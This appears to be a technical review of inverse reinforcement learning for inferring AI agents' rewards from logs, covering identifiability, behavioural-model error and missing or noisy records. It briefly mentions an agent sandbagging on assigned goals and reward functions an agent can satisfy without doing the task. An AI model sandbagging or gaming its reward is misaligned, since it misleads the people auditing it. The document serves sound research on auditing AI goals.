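On this model, the reward for the search itself must be −1.61, because searching leads to a state worth 1.61 and yet the agent searches only half the time. Looking at the first decision alone would give a reward of 0, since the agent seems indifferent. The path formula also gives −1.61. With that reward, the three paths have weights $e^0=1$, $e^{-1.61}=0.2$ and $e^{-1.61+1.39}=0.8$, which add up to 2, so their probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40%, as in the log.

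The value of 1.61 is higher than the reward for submitting because it includes the bonus for randomness. An agent that submits 80% of the time receives an average reward of 1.11, and the entropy of an 80/20 choice adds 0.50. A real agent might not value open choices in this way, so the bonus is an assumption about its behaviour.

The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the state after a search is worth only half of 1.61 at the start, so the same log gives searching a reward of −0.80. With a discount factor of 0, the reward would be 0. We therefore can't tell from the log whether an agent dislikes searching or dislikes it less but also cares less about what comes later. The reward also depends on the convention that stopping is worth 0 in both states, and other conventions give different rewards for the same policy.

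The reward estimates also have sampling error. The standard error of log-odds estimated from 80 submissions and 20 stops is $\sqrt{1/80+1/20}=0.25$, so the 95% interval for the reward of submitting runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. The standard error for searching is also about 0.25, because it combines the error in the first decision with the error in $V$. Labelling mistakes can cause errors as large. If the judge mistook five stops for submissions, the true split was 75 to 25, and the reward of submitting is $\ln 3=1.10$ instead of 1.39.

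With only two decisions, the analyst can estimate the policy by counting. Cao and colleagues show that this estimate converges to the true policy if every state keeps recurring. A language-model agent's full state rarely recurs, so in practice the analyst has to describe states by features or let a neural network generalise between them.

### A posterior over rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives a posterior over reward functions instead of a single best estimate:

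$$p(R\mid\text{log})\propto p(R)\prod_t\frac{e^{Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_a e^{Q^*_R(s_t,a)}}.$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally ever after, if the reward is $R$. (A further constant can scale $Q^*$, as the temperature does above.)

The prior matters when there are few data. Suppose the analyst puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reward for submitting. After four submissions and one stop, the posterior mean is about 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. After 80 submissions and 20 stops, it is about 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The proportions are the same, but the larger sample moves the estimate further from the prior mean and close to 1.39. If the tests were locked in every run, the agent could never edit them, and the posterior for the reward of editing tests is the same as the prior. Reporting only a single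 best estimate would hide the fact that the runs gave no information about that reward.

The posterior also shows how errors in the two rewards are correlated. If the reward for submitting is higher than the analyst thinks, the reward for searching must be lower, or the agent would search more often. In the 200 runs under the maximum-entropy model, with a nearly flat prior, the correlation is about −0.8. The total reward for searching and then submitting is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.15. The analyst therefore knows the total more precisely than either reward alone, which separate error bars for the two rewards would not show.

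However, the posterior does not include uncertainty about the behavioural model. In the formula above, the agent chooses noisily now but expects to choose perfectly later. The state after a search is then worth 1.39, the value of its best action, and the reward for searching is −1.39 instead of −1.61. More data would narrow each model's posterior around its own figure.

Ziebart and colleagues object that the action-by-action model can give equally rewarding plans different probabilities, when they should be equally likely. In their example, three routes to a destination are equally good, but two share the same first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability, while the action-by-action model gives half to the route with a different first turn. On the taxi data, the maximum-entropy model did slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance against 77.3%. An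 agent that first picks a general approach and later works out the details might well fit the action-by-action model better, so it makes sense to test both on held-out runs.

The other limit is computation, because each candidate reward requires its own solution for $Q^*$ and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of situations. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple settings, such as small Markov decision processes with discrete states, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled much further.

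### Rewards from paired comparisons

Some logs record choices between finished outputs instead of steps in a run. A person sees two replies and picks the better one, or a model states which of two outcomes it prefers. The usual behavioural model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and sets

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

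This is the noisy choice rule from the soft Bellman equations, with two actions, a temperature of 1 and no later steps. If people choose $A$ over $B$ in 80 of 100 comparisons, $A$'s estimated score is 1.39 higher than $B$'s, again with a standard error of 0.25. Only differences between scores affect the choices, so the analyst can fix one score at 0.

If $A$ beats $B$ 80% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 80% of the time, the score differences add up to 2.77, so the model predicts that $A$ will beat $C$ 94% of the time. A clearly different result would mean that a single score per output does not describe the choices.

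Developers of language models use comparisons of this kind to train reward models, which then score the language model's replies during further training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process that lacks only a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. Human choices supply the missing reward, so the fitted scores reflect the preferences of the people who compared the replies. Finding out what the trained model ends up pursuing requires a separate inference from the model's own behaviour.

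### Linear, neural and code rewards

A linear reward is the easiest to fit and interpret. In the taxi study, the weights could be converted into seconds, and each additional road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds. However, a linear reward can only include features the analyst thought of. If the agent cares about whether the repair works and the features record only whether the tests passed, the weight on passing tests will reflect both.

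Neural networks can learn their own features. Gleave and Toyer show that the fitting procedure stays almost the same, with the gradient of the network's output replacing the feature counts. The argument from maximum entropy no longer applies, although they note that the method still seems to work well. For larger problems, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) proposed AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's. The discriminator contains a reward function, the learner trains on that reward, and the two improve in turn. AIRL does not need the transition probabilities in advance. However, the reward is spread over many network weights, so an analyst can probe it with test cases but can't simply read it.

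A third form is program code. An analyst can read a line such as "return 100 if the tests pass" and check it against cases that never occurred in the log. But code has no smooth gradient, so fitting it requires a search over programs. Code also works poorly on raw images, because it is hard to write a rule that recognises a cat from pixels.

### GRACE

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to conduct that search. The model is given some expert runs and some runs of a random policy, and writes a first set of reward functions in Python. The system scores each function on how well it separates expert states from the others, using AIRL's objective. It then returns the better functions to the language model to revise, along with states they scored wrongly. The best versions are kept for the next round, for up to 100 rounds. In some experiments, the system also trains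 an agent on the best reward function and adds the states the agent reaches to the negative examples. This exposes reward functions on which an agent can score well without doing the task.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three environments. The first was BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They used 20 levels, three of them newly written in case the language model had seen the public ones in training. The second was MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where they used four walking and hopping tasks. The third was the Clock app on Android phones, where people provided 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch.

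With eight expert runs per level, the BabyAI rewards reached an accuracy of 1.0 on runs held out from the search, as did the Android rewards. They gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state, but they could still differ from the true reward. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert run counted as an expert state, so the test mostly measured whether a reward could recognise a finished task. The Android negatives came from other apps, so a reward that did little more than recognise the Clock app could have separated most of them from the expert states.

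Training a new agent on the inferred reward is a harder test. For BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues compared such agents with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, an adversarial method that used 2,000 expert runs per level.

| BabyAI level | Success with true reward | GAIL, 2,000 expert runs | GRACE, 8 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTwoDoors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| OpenDoorLoc | 39% | 40% | 100% |
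| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| SortColors (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-task | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE needed far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, which scored near zero on most levels with only eight. But an agent's final success is an imperfect measure of how well GRACE recovered the true reward. On OpenDoorLoc, agents did better with the inferred reward than with the true one, because the true reward is given only on success, while GRACE's can also be given for partial progress. The new levels, which best guard against memorised answers, provide little evidence that GRACE recovers the true reward. It fell well short on one and tied at 9% on another, and no method succeeded on the third.

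On MuJoCo's Hopper task, training with a GRACE reward produced an average return of 2,143, close to the 2,212 from the true reward. Yet the code for one Hopper reward barely describes hopping. It scores a state by individual sensor readings, and its comments justify each rule by what is typical of expert states. For two of the readings, the comments describe a bonus for negative values, but the code subtracts points for any departure from zero. On the more complicated Humanoid task, GRACE reached at most 5,921, compared with 6,455 for the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs.

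The main advantage of writing a reward as code is that people can see what it rewards. The code for setting a timer gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. A reader can decide whether that is what the people in the demonstrations wanted. Sapora and colleagues also found rewards for OpenTwoDoors that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors, and rewards for SortColors that ignored where it put the balls. They say one relevant negative example is enough to correct such errors.

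The language model's background knowledge helps GRACE infer the purpose of a task from eight examples, but it can mislead someone auditing an AI system because it acts much like a strong prior in favour of ordinary purposes. Given logs of a coding agent that always passes its tests, GRACE would probably write a reward for working code, whether or not that was the agent's goal.

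## Which rewards can behaviour not tell apart?

The rewards computed for the search-and-submit runs depended on the convention that stopping is worth 0, and the analyst could not have checked that convention with a longer log. Cao and colleagues showed that when the agent is noisily optimal, the analyst can freely choose exactly one number for each state.

### One free number per state

In the soft Bellman equations, the policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$, so $\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting that and solving for the reward gives

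$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose the analyst knows the temperature and the discount factor, and has enough data to know the policy and the transition probabilities. The only unknown on the right is $V$, and any function $v$ of the state can take its place. To check this, pick a $v$, compute $R$ from the formula, and put both into the soft Bellman equation for the value of a state:

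$$\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{\left(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\right)/\lambda}=\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. For $\gamma<1$ the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so $v$ is the value function for this reward, and the resulting policy is the observed one. The proof requires the agent to take every action with positive probability.

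Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ rewards undetermined. With two states and two actions, there are four unknown rewards and two equations.

Here is an invented case of that size. An agent needs approval before it can deploy code. Without approval it can ask, which always succeeds, or wait. With approval it can deploy, which uses the approval up, or wait. The log shows that it asks 80% of the time when it lacks approval and deploys 80% of the time when it has it. With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, both of these reward functions fit the log perfectly:

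| | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for asking | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| Reward for waiting without approval | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for deploying | 1.39 | 5.39 |
| Reward for waiting with approval | 0 | 2 |
| Value of the state without approval | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Value of the state with approval | 3.22 | 7.22 |

Under $R_1$, asking is as rewarding as deploying. Under $R_2$, asking has negative reward, and the agent does it only in order to deploy. Someone deciding how far to trust this agent would want to know which is true, but can't find out from the log.

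### A second discount factor or environment

Each choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, which makes the two hard to separate. Data in which the future counts differently can separate them. Cao and colleagues consider two noisily optimal agents, or one agent observed twice, with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. The constant does not matter because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what the agent does. If the agents do not share a reward, the equations may have no solution.

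"Differ enough" has an exact meaning. Write $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$ for the second discount factor and the second set of transition probabilities. The requirement is that

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The left side is how much the reward changes when the analyst adds $w$ to the value function in the first setting, and the right side is the same for the second. A change that satisfied both sides would leave both policies as they were, so neither log could reveal it.

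In the approval example, either kind of change is enough to tell $R_1$ and $R_2$ apart. If the agent's discount factor were 0.9, $R_1$ would still predict 80% for both asking and deploying, but $R_2$ would predict 92% for asking and 58% for deploying. An analyst can rarely change an agent's discount factor but can often change its environment easily. Suppose requests for approval stop getting replies, so that asking and waiting both leave the agent where it was. Its choice then depends only on the immediate rewards. $R_1$ predicts that it will still ask 80% of the time, while $R_2$ predicts 35%.

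If the analyst sees a 35% rate of asking, the log-odds of asking are −0.61, which equals the reward for asking minus the reward for waiting. In the original environment the log-odds were 1.39. The difference of 2 is the discounted gain in value from getting approval, so the undiscounted gain is 4, which determines all four rewards up to a constant. With 100 decisions in each environment, the 95% interval around that 4 would run from about 2.7 to 5.3. Cao and colleagues point out that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

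The calculation also assumes that the agent is rewarded for the action itself. If it is rewarded for receiving approval rather than for asking, cutting off approvals changes the reward for asking, so the same reward function no longer applies to both logs.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. Cao and colleagues show that a finite number of steps can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout, the analyst knows what the final state is worth, and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states. The approval example meets these conditions. With one step left and nothing to gain afterwards, the agent would ask 80% of the time under $R_1$ and 35% under $R_2$. Many agents work under a step limit, so logs may already contain such evidence, but only if the agent knows how many steps remain.

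### Shaping, rescaling and exactly optimal behaviour

The difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Setting the potential to 0 without approval and −4 with it turns $R_1$ into $R_2$. The reward for asking, for example, goes from 1.39 to 1.39 + 0.5 × (−4) − 0 = −0.61. Over a whole run, the changes cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Every policy's return from $s_0$ therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

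Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking. An analyst can infer the scale from a noisy agent's policy only if they know the temperature, and analysts usually just set it to 1.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on an action's outcome, which adds another way to change the reward without changing behaviour. If a tool succeeds half the time, raising the reward for success by 10 and lowering the reward for failure by 10 leaves the average reward for using it unchanged, so a noisily optimal agent would behave exactly as before. They prove that, when the temperature is known, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave such an agent's policy unchanged.

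An exactly optimal agent reveals much less about its reward than a noisy one. Suppose the agent with the approval task always asks and always deploys. Its log shows that waiting is worse, but not by how much. Each equation from the noisy case becomes an inequality. According to Skalse and Abate, the analyst can choose any value function and then give the non-optimal actions any low enough reward. A log that shows all the optimal actions in every state is enough to work out the best policy, but almost never enough to rank the others. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the log does not even show which other actions would have been equally good.

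Noise helps because the behavioural model lets us use how often the agent makes a mistake to infer how much reward the mistake loses. This works only if the agent's mistakes follow the model and we have enough data to see them. At a low temperature, mistakes are so rare that the agent would look exactly optimal in a log of ordinary length. For exactly optimal agents, Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who showed that observing the agent in several well-chosen environments can determine, up to scale and a constant, a reward that depends only on the state.

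### Whether the remaining rewards agree

Skalse and Abate judge a source of data by whether it can answer the analyst's question, so some ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour that a reward $R$ produces and $g(R)$ the answer to the question under that reward. The data are sufficient if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$, so that all rewards that fit the observed behaviour give the same answer.

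By this standard, the approval log is good enough for some purposes. An engineer could train a second agent for the same job with any reward that fits the log, including $R_1$ and $R_2$, because they all rank every possible policy identically as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that this identical ranking holds for noisily optimal agents in general.

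The two rewards stop producing the same behaviour when the environment changes. If requests for approval get no reply, the best policy under $R_1$ is to keep asking, and the best under $R_2$ is never to ask. An engineer who trained an agent on the wrong reward would see no problem until the approval system broke.

Skalse and Abate show that a much smaller change can matter: if the transition probabilities differ at all, even in one state, some of the rewards that fit the original log imply different best policies in the new environment. By their measure of distance, the difference between these rewards can be as large as possible. For example, if we raise the reward for success by 1,000 and lower the reward for failure by 1,000, the average reward for using the tool that succeeds half the time stays the same. But if the tool succeeds 51% of the time in the new environment, the same adjustment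 adds 20 to that average, and larger adjustments can add any amount. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor for which the analyst computed it.

These worst-case results depend on rewards of unlimited size. An analyst with good grounds for thinking that no single outcome is worth 1,000 times as much as another could rule out the most extreme candidates, but those grounds have to come from outside the log. The change in the approval example is a more ordinary danger, since rewards no larger than 6 were enough to reverse the advice.

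### Reward or rationality

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be learned without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the policy $\pi=p(R)$ perfectly, in every situation, and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from it.

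1. *Behaviour is compatible with every reward.* For any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Observing more situations does not help, because the policy already covers all of them.
2. *The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations.* Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity.
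3. *No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.* A program that produces the planner and the reward needs only one more short instruction, to apply one to the other, and it produces the policy.
4. *Some absurd explanations are nearly that simple.* Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines produce a planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero. A few different lines produce a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. A third version reverses both, so that the person hates everything they do and always picks what they hate most.
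5. *Every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.* Reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, and the behaviour is the same.
6. *The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones.* It has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and the policy does not contain that information.

If all six steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, given a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Step 6 is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about people: cultures differ over what counts as rational, individuals change their minds about it, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour. None of this evidence is about software, so the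 conjecture might fail for an agent with a simple purpose and few biases.

Even without step 6, the argument is a serious problem for inferring rewards from behaviour. Step 5 already implies that simplicity gives no good reason to think the agent in the approval example wants to deploy code, rather than wanting to avoid deploying it and being consistently bad at avoiding it. "About as simple" allows a difference of a few bits, and under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference would make one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the other. But which explanation was more probable would depend on the programming language, not on the agent.

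Changing the measure of complexity does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores its reward is still among the simplest explanations when complexity includes running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations in step 4 but probably allow mixtures of them.

### What can separate the two

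People do infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. Noisy optimality is a strong assumption of this kind. A weaker one, that the agent usually gets what it wants when the choice is easy, would rule out the reversed explanation in step 5 but would not separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. It is an open question how weak the assumptions can be and still give a useful answer.

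The other reply is to look at the planner directly. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand must be better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. If Alice were a program, her code could show which reward she had. Code for winning money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, while code for flattering Bob would estimate that chance from his behaviour and call when it was below a half.

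Reading the code works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The weights of a neural network are not named, so an analyst would first have to work out what its internal quantities represent.

Developers of AI systems can also gather evidence by assigning an agent a goal and measuring how well it does. An agent that reliably achieves assigned goals is unlikely to systematically defeat its own purposes. This inference assumes that the agent uses the same planner for its own goals as for assigned ones, an assumption that could fail if the agent is sandbagging.

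### When the assumed model is wrong

Every analyst assumes some behavioural model, and that model will be wrong in some respect. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular error if every reward it fits to the data still agrees with the true reward on the question the analyst wants to answer. They prove which errors the standard models are robust to.

If the analyst assumes the wrong temperature, the inferred ranking of policies is still correct. For example, if the true temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every inferred reward is half its true size, up to the ambiguities already described. For noisily optimal models, this is the only error guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

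Finding the best policy is less demanding than ranking all policies, and the action-by-action model from Bayesian IRL tolerates much more error when that is the only goal. The agent's mistakes can follow any pattern as long as it takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. An agent that fits the maximum-entropy model does not always meet this condition, because the bonus for keeping options open can make it favour an inferior action. The model that assumes exact optimality is the most fragile. Skalse and Abate find no error that it tolerates, even when the goal is only to find the best policy.

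Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be serious for all of these models. Suppose the agent in the approval example has reward $R_1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, but the analyst assumes 0.6. One reward that then fits the log perfectly gives −30.2 for asking, 49.8 for deploying, 18.4 for waiting with approval and −1.6 for waiting without it. At the true discount factor, the best policy under this reward is never to ask, which is the opposite of the best policy under $R_1$. Another reward that fits perfectly gives −6.2 for asking and 9.8 for deploying, and asking is still best under it. An error of 0.1 therefore need not reverse the conclusion, but the log does not rule out a reversal.

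Mistaken beliefs about the transition probabilities can mislead the analyst in the same way. Suppose requests for approval never get a reply, but the analyst believes they always succeed. An agent with $R_1$ asks 80% of the time whether or not requests succeed. The analyst could then infer $R_2$, which fits this behaviour perfectly under the mistaken belief. But since asking actually achieves nothing, the best policy under $R_2$ is never to ask, while the best policy under $R_1$ is to keep asking. Such mistaken beliefs are realistic for logs of AI agents, because the analyst may not know how often a tool failed or what the agent was told about it.

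Skalse and Abate prove what could go wrong with unlimited data, but not how often it does. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues as evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In those experiments, wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced the errors.

### Discounting that is not exponential

All the models so far use exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. In studies of people and other animals, hyperbolic discounting often fits behaviour better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how quickly the weight falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to hyperbolic discounting and to every other way of weighting future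 rewards.

Their main example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting rules out reversals of this kind.

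The same reward can therefore lead to three different behaviours, depending on how the agent deals with its changing preferences. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise and goes home at once. An analyst who saw the naive behaviour and assumed an optimal agent with exponential discounting would conclude that buying a gym membership is at least as rewarding as going home, even though buying one has a cost.

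Suppose the analyst does know how the agent discounts and which type it is. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that the policy determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state, as before. The inferred reward is then enough to predict the same agent's behaviour in the same environment.

It is not adequate for working out what a more consistent agent should do with the same reward, which someone would need to know to help the naive gym member. If the two ways of discounting give the next step different weights relative to the present one, then in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, any reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed policy but a different policy under the other way of discounting. Hyperbolic discounting with $k=1$ and exponential discounting with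 $\gamma=0.5$ both give the next step half the weight of the present one, and first differ at the step after that. For pairs like this one, Skalse and Abate prove only that the ambiguity matters in some environment.

The theorems also apply to an agent that counts the next few steps fully and ignores everything later, which may describe some software agents better than hyperbolic discounting does. An analyst who infers a reward from such an agent and uses it to predict the behaviour of a successor that plans further ahead would face the same ambiguity.

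## What can be recovered when parts of the record are missing or wrong?

A coding agent makes 100 decisions just after running its tests. It submits all 25 times the tests pass and tries again all 75 times they fail. The logger stored the decisions but not the test results, so all 100 entries appear to show the same situation. An analyst who applies the noisy choice rule at a temperature of 1 infers that the agent prefers retrying to submitting by ln 3 = 1.10.

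The agent follows a rule that depends on the missing field and has no such preference. The 1.10 only reflects how often its tests failed. On easier tasks, where 60% of the tests pass, the agent would submit 60% of the time, but the analyst would still predict 25%.

Knowing what is missing does not solve the problem. Suppose the analyst knows that a quarter of the tests passed. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the agent submits after a pass and $p_0$ the chance that it submits after a fail. The log shows only that

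$$0.25\,p_1+0.75\,p_0=0.25.$$

The true rule, with $p_1=1$ and $p_0=0$, satisfies this equation. So does an agent that ignores its tests and submits a quarter of the time, and so does one that submits after a third of its failures and never after a pass. More entries of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, but a few stored test results could. Three passes each followed by a submission and seven failures each followed by a retry would be about 480 times as probable under the true rule as under a constant 25% chance of submitting. If the files from each decision survive, the analyst can also rerun the tests.

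### Completing the hidden steps

Often a field is missing at only some steps, and the entries around the gap limit what the missing values could have been. Much of the work on this problem comes from robotics research on occlusion, where an obstacle blocks a robot's view of the agent it is watching.

The simplest way to handle hidden steps is to drop them. Osa and colleagues describe a 2014 method that does this by computing feature averages from observable states only. The comparison with the model's averages is fair if those cover the same states, but then a feature that occurs only in hidden states has no effect on the fit.

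Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, instead filled the gaps with a standard statistical procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Guess the reward weights and compute the policy they imply.
2. For each run, consider every way of completing the hidden steps, and weight each by its probability given the visible steps and the current policy.
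3. Compute the average feature counts over the completed runs, using those weights.
4. Fit new reward weights to these averages with maximum-entropy IRL, and return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the average in step 3 as

$$\hat\phi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{Y}\sum_{Z}P(Z\mid Y;\theta)\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_k(s_t,a_t),$$

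where $Y$ is the visible part of a run, $Z$ is one way of completing it, $N$ is the number of runs and $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th feature.

EM works in the following invented case. Before entering a command, an agent looks it up in the manual or guesses. The analyst knows that a command works 90% of the time after a look-up and 30% of the time after a guess. In 200 runs the agent does each 100 times, so it has no preference, and 120 of the commands work. The logger then loses the first action (the look-up or guess) in two-thirds of the runs where the command worked. That leaves 40 visible look-ups, 80 visible guesses and 80 gaps.

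Dropping the gaps gives log-odds of ln(40/80) = −0.69, a clear preference for guessing. EM can start from that estimate, which puts the chance of a look-up at one third. Given that the command worked, the chance of a look-up is

$$\frac{0.9\times\frac13}{0.9\times\frac13+0.3\times\frac23}=0.6,$$

so the 80 gaps count as 48 look-ups and 32 guesses. The completed totals are 88 and 112, and the log-odds rise to −0.24. The next two rounds give −0.08 and −0.02, and the estimate converges to the correct value of 0.

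The entries that EM fills in add no information, so an analyst who treated all 200 entries as observed would report a standard error of 0.14 for the final log-odds, when it is actually about 0.17. The method also relies on entries being missing at random, which they are here because the chance of a gap depends only on whether the command worked. If the logger lost look-ups more often than guesses among the successful runs, EM would converge to the wrong answer unless the observation model described that loss. In the log without test results, EM would stay at any pair $p_1$, $p_0$ that satisfied the equation.

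EM can also settle on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) explains that the problem is no longer convex because the averages in step 3 depend on the reward being fitted. The usual remedy is to restart from several random guesses, which takes time.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of this computing time in a simulation. A robot watched two guards patrol a hallway, inferred their rewards, and then had to reach a target without being seen. When the robot could see little of the patrol, standard EM ran out of time in more than half of the trials. An incremental version, which adds each new run to the stored averages, was about as accurate and up to four times faster. When the robot could see the whole patrol, it reached the target in about 65% of trials with the incremental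 version and at most 40% with standard EM.

### Entries that may be wrong

EM can handle both missing and wrong entries if the analyst knows how likely each kind of error is. In step 2, the analyst then weights each possible run by multiplying its probability under the current policy by the probability that the run would have produced the recorded entries.

Picking the most likely reading of each entry separately throws away information from the entries around it. Suppose a garbled command looks 60% likely to have deleted a file and 40% likely to have saved it, and the agent opens the same file at the next step. The command would be read as a deletion on its own, but the next step shows that it was almost certainly a save.

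In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) tested both approaches with a robot that had to slip past a patrolling robot. The patroller was mostly out of sight, so the learner also used a microphone to estimate the patroller's position and movement from the loudness of its motion. There were too many possible patrols to list, so the learner sampled them. In simulation, weighing whole patrols worked better than reading each sound separately, and its advantage grew with the noise. With physical robots, weighing whole patrols succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, reading sounds separately in 4, and moving at a random time in 1. Ten attempts per method are too few to establish that weighing whole patrols is better than reading sounds separately on physical robots.

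An entry can also be accurate but describe someone else, as could happen in a log where several agents write without signing their entries. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) gives each observation a hidden label for its source and estimates the labels together with the behaviour. In a simulated grid world, treating every observation as the subject's own caused large errors when other sources were present. With rough information about the sources, the method learned rewards nearly as good as those from perfect records, even with 13 other sources. That information gave the true source a probability of 0.6 four times in five, and otherwise gave that probability to a random source.

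In a harder simulation of a robot sorting onions, estimates that used this kind of source information became very accurate after four demonstrations. When the program treated every source as equally likely, or kept only the most likely observations, more demonstrations did not reduce the error.

### Summing over the gaps

Suresh and Doshi use marginal maximum a posteriori (marginal MAP) estimation. They combine a likelihood summed over every possible run with a prior on the reward weights, then search directly for the reward with the highest posterior probability, rather than alternating between filling in missing data and refitting as EM does.

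The sum can have an enormous number of terms. On a 4×4 grid with four moves, there are 64 combinations of state and action, so five hidden steps have about a billion possible completions. The program therefore narrows the list by searching forwards from the last visible entry before the gap and backwards from the first one after it.

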